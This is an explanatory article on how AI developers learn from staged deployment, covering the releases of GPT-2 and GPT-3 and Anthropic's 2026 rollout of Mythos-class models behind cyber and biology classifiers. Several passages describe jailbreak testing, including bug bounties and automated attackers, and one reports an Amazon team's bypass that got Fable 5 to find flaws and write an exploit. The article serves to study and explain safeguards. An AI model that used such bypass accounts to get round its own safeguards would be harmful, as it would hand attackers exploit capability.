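# What AI developers can learn from real-world use before releasing more capable models widely

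## What does it mean to learn from deployment before a wider release?

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4.7 to all its customers with new safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Safeguards are measures that keep people from using a model for harm, such as training the model to refuse, blocking dangerous requests, restricting access or monitoring use. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that what it learned from "the real-world deployment of these safeguards" would help it work towards a broad release of "Mythos-class models", meaning models at least as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

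Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a week earlier but had given it only to a group of large companies and some forty other organisations because of its skill with software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but said that it first needed better ways to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine these safeguards on an Opus model that posed less risk. The first such model was Opus 4.7, which had weaker cyber skills than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had experimented with ways to reduce those skills during training. The April announcement specified no measurement or threshold, so it left open how results would affect the decision on a wider release.

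### The loop

Learning from deployment is a repeated cycle that starts with limiting exposure to the model. A developer can do this through a restricted release, which gives access only to its own staff or vetted outside users. It can also open the model to any customer, which is called a general release, and limit what customers can get out of it.

Next the developer observes production traffic, which consists of real requests and responses rather than prompts written by testers. This requires keeping records. In June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, it began requiring all traffic on models of that class to be retained for 30 days. It said this would help it catch new kinds of attack, including attacks spread over many requests, and find harmless requests that its safeguards had wrongly blocked. Under zero data retention, the developer keeps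 no copy of a customer's requests and responses, so it can't go back and look for such patterns.

The developer then uses the traffic, users' complaints and outside researchers' reports to identify errors and change the safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this step for a system that blocked far too many harmless biology questions. The system worked from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, defining what to permit and what to block. Staff rewrote the rules to specify in detail which harmless uses to permit, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then used the revised rules to produce new training data and retrained the system.

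Developers then test the retrained system again. It should let more harmless questions through, but it must still catch the harmful ones, and a change that helps with the first can weaken the second without any user complaining. Anthropic says it checked both.

The developer waits until then to decide whether to widen access, leave it as it is or reduce it. This process can lead the developer to tighten safeguards as well as loosen them. After Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a stricter system that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

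### Three ways to limit exposure

Staged release predates all of these models; OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The term covers quite different arrangements, which expose different things and yield different evidence. Anthropic used three of them between April and June 2026.

One way to learn from deployment before a wider release is to give the strong model to a few selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The developer can then observe what the model can do at full capability in real work and how it behaves. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which reports the developer's tests, that the findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards. The developer learns much less about how well safeguards would work with the public, because the selected users do tasks such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's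 permission to find weak points), which is the kind of work that safeguards for everyone else are meant to block.

Another approach is to release a weaker model widely with the new safeguards. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, which its own chart placed behind Mythos Preview, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. Anyone can then attack the safeguards, but a failure exposes only the weaker model's abilities. The developer can observe how often ordinary customers are blocked and some of the ways people try to get around the blocks. It must still infer whether the same safeguards would hold on a stronger model.

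The remaining option is to give everyone the strong model behind deliberately broad safeguards and narrow them later. Fable 5 launched this way, with almost all biology queries blocked. Everyone can use the strong model's abilities in the fields left open, but anyone who defeats the safeguards can use the rest too. The developer can observe blocks and attempted bypasses on the model it is worried about instead of extrapolating from a weaker one. Anthropic justified this approach by arguing that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company had said in June that it was starting out more conservative and would improve the safeguards over time.

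These differences matter when someone cites "experience from deployment" as a reason to open access. Several months of use by fifty hand-picked security teams without notable problems is evidence about how the model behaves for those teams, but poor evidence about how a block will work with millions of strangers, some of them hostile.

### One request, followed through

Suppose the owner of a small online shop pastes her login page's code into Fable 5 and asks whether it has any security holes.

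Her request goes to a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or responses and flags or blocks dangerous ones. The design varies by model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes two stages for Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model. On every request, a probe reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). Whatever the probe flags goes to a second model trained to judge the input and output. The checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger one even when the user's own words are harmless.

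What makes her question hard to classify is that it is dual use, that is, useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. She wants to repair the page. A thief with a copy of the same code wants to break in, and he can type exactly the same words. To deal with this, Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four classes:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them.
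- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Security professionals do this daily, and only the question of who is asking, and with what authority, separates their work from a crime. Fable 5's classifiers should block it too.
- Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
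- Benign uses, such as debugging and secure coding, should pass.

The shop owner's question falls somewhere between the last two. If the classifier had flagged it at Fable 5's launch, the system would have sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told her so instead of refusing outright. This is called a fallback. Because her request was harmless, the flag would have been a false positive.

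When a classifier blocks a harmless request, it may be working as Anthropic intended. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, because doing so lets fewer harmful ones through. This band of requests is the safety margin, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A count of false positives therefore cannot by itself show that a classifier is working badly. Some of them result from the deliberate margin, and the developer has to ask whether the added protection still justifies them.

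Now say the thief sends the code and the classifier lets it through. This is missed misuse, also called a false negative. Two ratios describe how a safeguard does on both kinds of error. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are in fact harmful. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier flags 50 requests including 9 of those 10, its recall is 90% and its precision only 18%. A wider safety margin tends to raise recall and lower precision. (The numbers are invented, but low precision is what one should expect wherever harmful requests are rare.)

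If the classifier stops the thief, he may try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they allow. A minor jailbreak only allows requests within the safety margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak allows a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak allows a whole class of them.

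How serious a missed request or jailbreak is depends on uplift, which is what the model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other tools already give. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw in December 2021 would count as severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to do the same thing scores zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. So a developer who finds a missed request in its logs needs to know what else the person could have used before it can judge how much damage the miss could do.

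The shop owner might also hire a security consultant to attack her own site. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block him, even if he is honest. Developers run trusted access programmes for people like him, giving vetted users a model with some safeguards relaxed. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it invited security professionals to join one such programme, its Cyber Verification Program. These programmes use an application to establish who is asking, which works better than relying on a classifier that sees little more than text.

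### Two neighbouring practices

Developers also test models before release, which produces a different kind of evidence. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks in a bug bounty. More than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Testers choose their own prompts, so they can try the worst requests they can think of without waiting for a criminal to send them, and nobody outside gets hurt if the model complies. But they have to guess what mix of requests real customers will send, and what oddities those customers' code and files will contain. Developers can see that mix in production traffic, but the worst requests appear there only if somebody happens to make them, which is one reason why the loop includes its own testing step.

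The other practice is to release a model early so that society can adapt to it. This was a large part of the case for Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's partners access to Mythos Preview. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software before then, and its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious ones. Here the software industry does the learning, and success is measured by the software it repairs. The programme could therefore succeed completely without Anthropic learning anything about how to stop a thief from using the model.

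One release can serve both purposes, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other. The 10,000 flaws show that the model is capable and that defenders benefit from it, but not whether a classifier would still work if the model were open to everyone. If anything, they suggest that a classifier failure would do more harm.

Deployment also produces more evidence of some problems than of others. The shop owner who gets a weaker answer is told about it and may complain, while the thief who gets a good answer keeps quiet. A developer that wants to widen access based on what it has seen in use therefore has to work out what use can reveal about a model and its safeguards, and what it can't reveal however long the developer watches.

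## What did the staged releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3 teach?

In February 2019 OpenAI published a version of its language model GPT-2 that was 8% of the size of the full model, and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page in fairly coherent prose. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

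### Four steps in nine months

At that point OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began to speak of a "staged release", by which it meant publishing a family of models one at a time and studying the effects after each step. The table gives sizes in parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

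| 2019 | Version that anyone could download | What OpenAI reported at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A list of feared misuses |
| May | 355 million | More risk than the small version, much less than the full one; many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones; more than five groups had replicated the model |
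| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A slight further rise in credibility; no strong evidence of misuse |

People ran these models on their own computers, so OpenAI had no production traffic to study. It relied on public information and on outside researchers, to whom it gave the larger versions early. By August OpenAI had four research partners, and its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes their work. Cornell University studied how easily people believe machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still recognise GPT-2's text after someone has trained the model further on a specialised subject.

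The Cornell work had the clearest influence on the decision. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. (A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.) OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious. Cornell then compared versions of GPT-2 on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355 million parameter version scored 6.07, the 774 million parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, as OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported in November. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774 million parameter version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it.

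This is a sensible use of staging, because once a version is public, the developer can estimate how much danger the next one would add, which is easier than estimating the model's total danger. But the survey measured how believable a text is, while much of the original worry was about how many texts a model could produce and how cheaply. A propagandist who can produce ten thousand mediocre articles for almost nothing may not care much whether their believability score is 6.72 or 6.91.

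Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI also lacked a reliable way to detect generated text. In August it had estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI still published the full model, partly to help research on detection.

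By then other organisations had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 offered less protection than it had in February. Some outsiders thought it had never offered much. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI could have weighed both objections without observing any users, because they concern what other people could already do.

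### What finding little misuse could show

OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of GPT-2 misuse. It found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues (2019) sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill and few resources, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and highly skilled, well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. The people who discussed misuse on the forums seemed to understand little about machine learning. The researchers warned that this did not rule out misuse, because state-level actors are much harder to monitor.

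The monitoring gave OpenAI decent evidence about amateurs who talked in public, but almost none about the professional attackers who kept quiet and had the most skill and money.

GPT-2's weakness may also explain the lack of misuse. OpenAI reported that users needed a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics, but the model could do badly on technical ones. A spammer in 2019 had templates and cheap human writers, and may have found GPT-2 not worth the trouble. If that is why nobody misused it, the finding will not hold as models improve. In November, OpenAI wrote that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

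Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director when GPT-2 was released. In a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compared predictions of AI risk to bets on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be wrong about when. A quiet nine months is therefore much stronger evidence that OpenAI was wrong about when the harms would come than that it was wrong about the harms themselves.

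The evidence also always came from smaller versions than the one OpenAI was considering releasing. Before November, OpenAI had shared the full model only with partners, and the 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months. OpenAI could fairly conclude that the last step had caused no visible trouble and that the next one was small. That was a reasonable case for taking one more step with this model, but even perfect monitoring over so short a time would have revealed little about rare events.

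OpenAI could withhold the next size of GPT-2, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI took a different approach to releasing GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it opened access through an API, which lets a developer's program send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and receive a reply, without giving the developer a copy of the model. OpenAI found it hard to predict what people would do with its models, so it considered this safer than open-sourcing them, "where access cannot be adjusted" (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*). OpenAI said it also chose an API because selling access would help pay for its research, and because few but large companies could afford to run such large models themselves.

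The API began as a private beta, with OpenAI choosing who got in. OpenAI said it did this because it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology, according to Gilbane's *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface* (2020). By September, it had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). It reviewed what customers planned to build, capped how much text they could generate and how fast, and tested riskier uses with a handful of customers first. It could now see misuse in its own records and cut off the people responsible.

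Almost two years later, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Its main finding was that misuse often took different forms from those OpenAI had feared most. The company had worried above all about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and had built its rules and detection systems around misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that writes code. In practice, it caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses, and had foreseen others but not expected them to be so common.

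A smaller lesson, which OpenAI reported in a footnote, concerns the length of GPT-3's output. People in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI expected long machine-written text to be the danger and limited output length. It then ran a pilot in which some customers could generate longer text, and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. The pilot directly supports the finding about the limits, but the idea about short posts is a new guess about attackers that OpenAI would have to test separately.

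Use of the API also exposed faults in OpenAI's tests. Existing academic test sets often did not reflect the misuse the company saw, partly because their prompts read differently from those of real users. OpenAI built its own classifiers for content such as hate speech, harassment and self-harm, then used them to filter the training data of later models. It admitted it had responded more slowly to some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

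All of this is good evidence that OpenAI's forecasts had missed things, but weaker evidence that the feared misuse was rare. The comparison covers only the misuse that OpenAI detected, and some kinds are far easier to detect than others. Racist role-play is recognisable from a single exchange, whereas a request for three cheerful posts about a candidate looks the same whether it comes from a volunteer or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI didn't give a total number of users to compare with its "hundreds of actors", or estimate how many actors it had missed, though it openly asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect. Frequency is also a poor guide to harm, because one successful influence operation could matter more than a great deal of spam for bogus pills.

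### The dispute of March 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained the reasoning behind this approach, which it called iterative deployment. A company releases successive systems and learns about safety and misuse from how people use them. The approach was also meant to give society time to adapt and to bring people the benefits of AI.

The theory contrasts two ways AI might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. In a "discontinuous" world, AI suddenly goes from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers can only practice for that moment, by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2 but now believed in a "continuous" world, where AGI is one point in a series of increasingly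 useful systems and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

Miles Brundage liked most of the document but objected to its account of the GPT-2 release. He had led policy research at OpenAI, had worked on the release, and was the first author of the 2022 lessons. He wrote on X that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of its caution had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

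The documents from 2019 mostly support his view. OpenAI said then that it was worried about spam, fake news and impersonation, and those worries don't depend on a theory of AGI. The other side can fairly point out that OpenAI withheld the full model in February and announced further steps only in May. But holding a model back, studying it and then releasing it in parts is much of what iterative deployment involves.

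Brundage cared about this because he saw the passage as setting a burden of proof for later decisions, under which people who raise concerns are alarmists unless they have "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He has a point, because if a quiet outcome is taken as proof that the caution was excessive, every precaution that works or turns out to be unnecessary will look like a mistake afterwards. OpenAI did not know in February 2019 how the year would go, and one purpose of the staged release was to find out.

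OpenAI's argument for learning from the current system assumes that the next one will resemble it, in that people will want similar things from both and safeguards that work on one will have a good chance of working on the other. But the company called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also expected that some models might one day be too risky for ordinary release, and that it might limit those to trusted users.

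Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, criticized the assumption in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that progress includes phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the new threats. He considered GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 plausible past examples, and expected the most important ones to come later. In his view, a developer who waits for visible harm while capabilities grow exponentially will respond too late. How well safeguards carry over to a stronger model is an empirical question, but he is right that a smooth record so far cannot settle it.

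Mowshowitz still supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, with proper precautions. He thought it could work very well, but only if the developer also used it to figure out when to stop. OpenAI had only hinted at such a rule in its earlier releases. In August 2019 it wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, or a partner's findings, could change its plan to publish the full model, but it did not say how much misuse or which findings. In 2022 it wrote that it had ended the waiting list for the GPT-3 API after "building more confidence" in its ability to detect and respond to misuse, but it published no figure for how good that ability had to be.

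## How did Anthropic move from a restricted model to a general release in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Nine weeks later it began selling a slightly stronger model to anyone, with safeguards. OpenAI had taken nine months to release all of GPT-2. Three days after Anthropic's launch, a US government order led it to switch the new model off for everyone. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with tighter cyber safeguards, then loosened the biology safeguards in August and the cyber safeguards in September.

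### A restricted model and a weaker public one

Project Glasswing began on 7 April. Anthropic expected its partners to look for flaws in their own software and to test their systems by attacking them, and it set aside up to $100 million of free use for the programme. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It planned to make a later model of the same class generally available, rather than Mythos Preview itself.

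Anthropic published a first report on 22 May. It wrote that Mozilla, while testing Mythos Preview, had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated as serious, and 90.6% were real flaws. Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, and several maintainers had asked it to slow down.

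Anthropic concluded that the limit on software security is now checking and fixing flaws, rather than finding them. This is useful to anyone who runs software, but it doesn't help much in deciding which requests from strangers to block. In the update, Anthropic didn't mention any safeguard it had changed because of what its partners did.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to all customers, with safeguards that blocked requests for prohibited or high-risk cyber work. Opus 4.6 had no such blocks. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz summarised the system card as showing that the new model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. If he was right, anyone who got past a block on Opus 4.7 gained little they couldn't already get from Opus 4.6. In late May, Anthropic released Opus 4.8, which did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, though Anthropic judged that it did not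 advance beyond Mythos Preview.

On 22 May, Anthropic said publicly that no company, including itself, had developed safeguards strong enough for a wider release. On 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, it wrote that it had "yet to develop" them. It released Fable 5 one week later.

### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had the new safeguards. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic now called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

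Anthropic did not explain how this fitted with what it had written a week before. Part of the answer may be that it lowered one of its requirements: on 2 June it had said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, but Fable 5's were only meant to be strong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says the company put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and left precision for later. In the month before the launch, it had also doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

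Competition may have mattered too. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks called the release partly competitive, "plain and simple". He also defended the release, arguing that a capability only 200 organisations have does little for the security of everyone else, who need to examine their own code too. But Fable 5 at launch blocked much of the security work he had in mind, so his argument fits the later versions better.

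The safeguards had to limit substantial capabilities. The table compares Mythos 5 without safeguards to Mythos Preview and to Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model publicly available until then.

| Share of tasks or attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description of it | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Making a program crash, with no hint where the flaw is | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
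| Writing a working exploit for part of Firefox | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

The models differ moderately at finding flaws and enormously at exploiting them. (The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so 88.4% is not the success rate of an attack on a real user.)

Because of the fallback, Fable 5 should perform like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. In a test that asked the model to build exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flags came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so Fable 5 had often done some of the work by then. The test didn't include attempts to get around the classifiers.

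Other tests included the bug bounty, in which more than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner that Anthropic did not name sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against the model for 400 turns at a time, letting the attacker start again whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models, although most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of the live system on more complex and realistic tasks.

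The most concerning result was that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quickly made progress towards a universal jailbreak. A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one person, and how much it proves depends heavily on that person's skill. If a skilled team can get partway in a short time, a determined attacker with months to spend might get further. Anthropic accepted that it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

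Most customers would hardly have noticed the safeguards. Anthropic's early data showed a fallback to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. But that average covers all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or network security. A biologist could expect a fallback on most questions in her field.

One safeguard lasted only two days in its original form. Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards, so it limited how far Fable 5 would help people build frontier AI models. In a blog post the day after the launch, Willison (2026) quoted the system card's description of the safeguard. It would make the model less effective in roughly 0.03% of traffic, without notifying the user or falling back to another model. Willison thought it was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced it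 with a fallback to an Opus model. The card's changelog gives no reason, but there was a good reason to make the change. Customers who don't know that a safeguard has intervened can't complain that it was wrong, so the developer loses one of its main ways of finding false positives.

### What Opus 4.7 contributed

The order of events fits Anthropic's April plan to learn from Opus 4.7's safeguards first, but Anthropic has not documented whether the experience helped. In its launch posts, Glasswing updates and later safeguard announcements, it does not attribute any specific change in Fable 5's safeguards to the use of Opus 4.7 or to Glasswing.

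In the system card, Anthropic named sources other than Opus 4.7's traffic when it described how it built the cyber classifiers. The design followed its earlier research on classifiers trained from written rules. Staff gathered harmful cyber conversations, added variations that resembled the jailbreaks they were most concerned about, and then repeatedly added new attacks generated by automated attackers. They gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, since those would make large-scale abuse possible. Some of the original conversations may have come from Opus 4.7's traffic, but Anthropic didn't say where it got them.

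Anthropic probably learned something from running these blocks in public for almost two months. People were using the model for legitimate security work, including customers of a product called Claude Security, who used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic also described Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of ones it had already been running, and wrote in June that Glasswing had taught it "a great deal" about how to respond when models cross important capability thresholds. But outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether releasing Opus 4.7 first exposed a fault that ordinary testing would have missed, or how Fable 5 would have differed without that release.

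The wide safety margin on Fable 5 is weak evidence that Anthropic learned only a limited amount from Opus 4.7. If Anthropic had learned to reliably separate harmless security questions from harmful ones, it might have launched Fable 5 with a narrow margin. But a more dangerous model can justify a wider margin even when the classifier has improved.

Anthropic announced no earlier trial of the block on nearly all of biology, which customers first encountered with Fable 5. The new safeguards on Opus 4.7 concerned cyber misuse, and in biology Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons.

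### Amazon's report and the suspension

On Friday 12 June, the US government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

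The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division is a Glasswing partner. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. This account, including what Amazon found and what worried the government, comes from Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

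Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had all identified the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. If these tests are sound, the outputs in the report gave an attacker nothing new. The tests don't show what the same technique could have got Fable 5 to do on harder targets, where it is far ahead of those models. Anthropic said the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models and unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

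Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalls a model whenever someone finds one would stop almost all new releases. This argument is strong if officials knew the jailbreak was narrow. If they did not yet know, a temporary suspension is easier to defend, because Anthropic had been warning since April about what these models could do without good safeguards. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

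Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained the stricter classifier. The classifier's success rate of over 99% applies to one known technique and does not predict how well it would work against a new one. The extra false positives affected people doing routine coding and debugging, so by its own account Anthropic made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers to stop something it considered low-risk.

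Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, at least some government researchers thought the safeguards Fable 5 had when the order came were strong.

Mythos 5, the restricted version, returned first, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers around the world could use it again the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. It also opened a channel for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks and began drafting a shared scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

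In this case, unlike with Opus 4.7, Anthropic publicly linked a change to a safeguard to an event after release. Information from outside researchers who had searched for a weakness led to a new classifier in under three weeks.

### Loosening the safeguards

On 7 August Anthropic introduced the retrained biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

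Anthropic then loosened its cybersecurity restrictions on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, customers could now use the public model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. The system still redirected requests for penetration testing and for scans for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Some of that reduction came from allowing work that the old rules had blocked, so not all of it reflects a more accurate classifier.

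The new line between finding and exploiting flaws matches the results at Fable 5's launch, when the gap between Mythos 5 and the older public model was far larger for exploits than for finding flaws. Anthropic did not cite those results as its reason. Anthropic now also allowed customers to ask for much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to obtain in the June dispute, namely a list of flaws in a piece of software. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim in June that the finding was minor, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since Anthropic made both judgements.

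Customer complaints had some influence on these changes. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Such complaints are evidence that a safeguard hinders users. They also give a developer a commercial reason to relax it, so someone needs to check separately that it still stops harmful requests.

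Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards included attempts by two outside organisations to break them and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, whereas in June it had claimed that nobody had found a universal one. The draft severity scale measures other things besides breadth, so the September statement does not by itself rule out a universal jailbreak of lower severity.

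Anthropic wrote in Fable 5.1's system card that the model had greater cyber capabilities than its predecessor and therefore needed a wider safety margin while work on the classifiers continued. Its safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Restricted access continued alongside the general release. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only to a set of US organisations. It also enrolled the first life scientists in a new access programme it had developed with the government. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, each with access to the company's most capable models. Security teams can apply for the tier that suits their work, and members of Project Glasswing are to move into one called Specialized Access.

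## How does production traffic show whether a safeguard is set too tight or too loose?

A safeguard is too tight if it blocks many harmless requests for little extra protection, and too loose if it lets harmful ones through. Production traffic contains both kinds of error, but a developer can count wrongly blocked requests far more easily than harmful ones that got through. In August and September 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards would intervene about 85% less often in biology and around 60% less often in cybersecurity. Interpreting those figures requires knowing how a developer uses its logs to build a new classifier.

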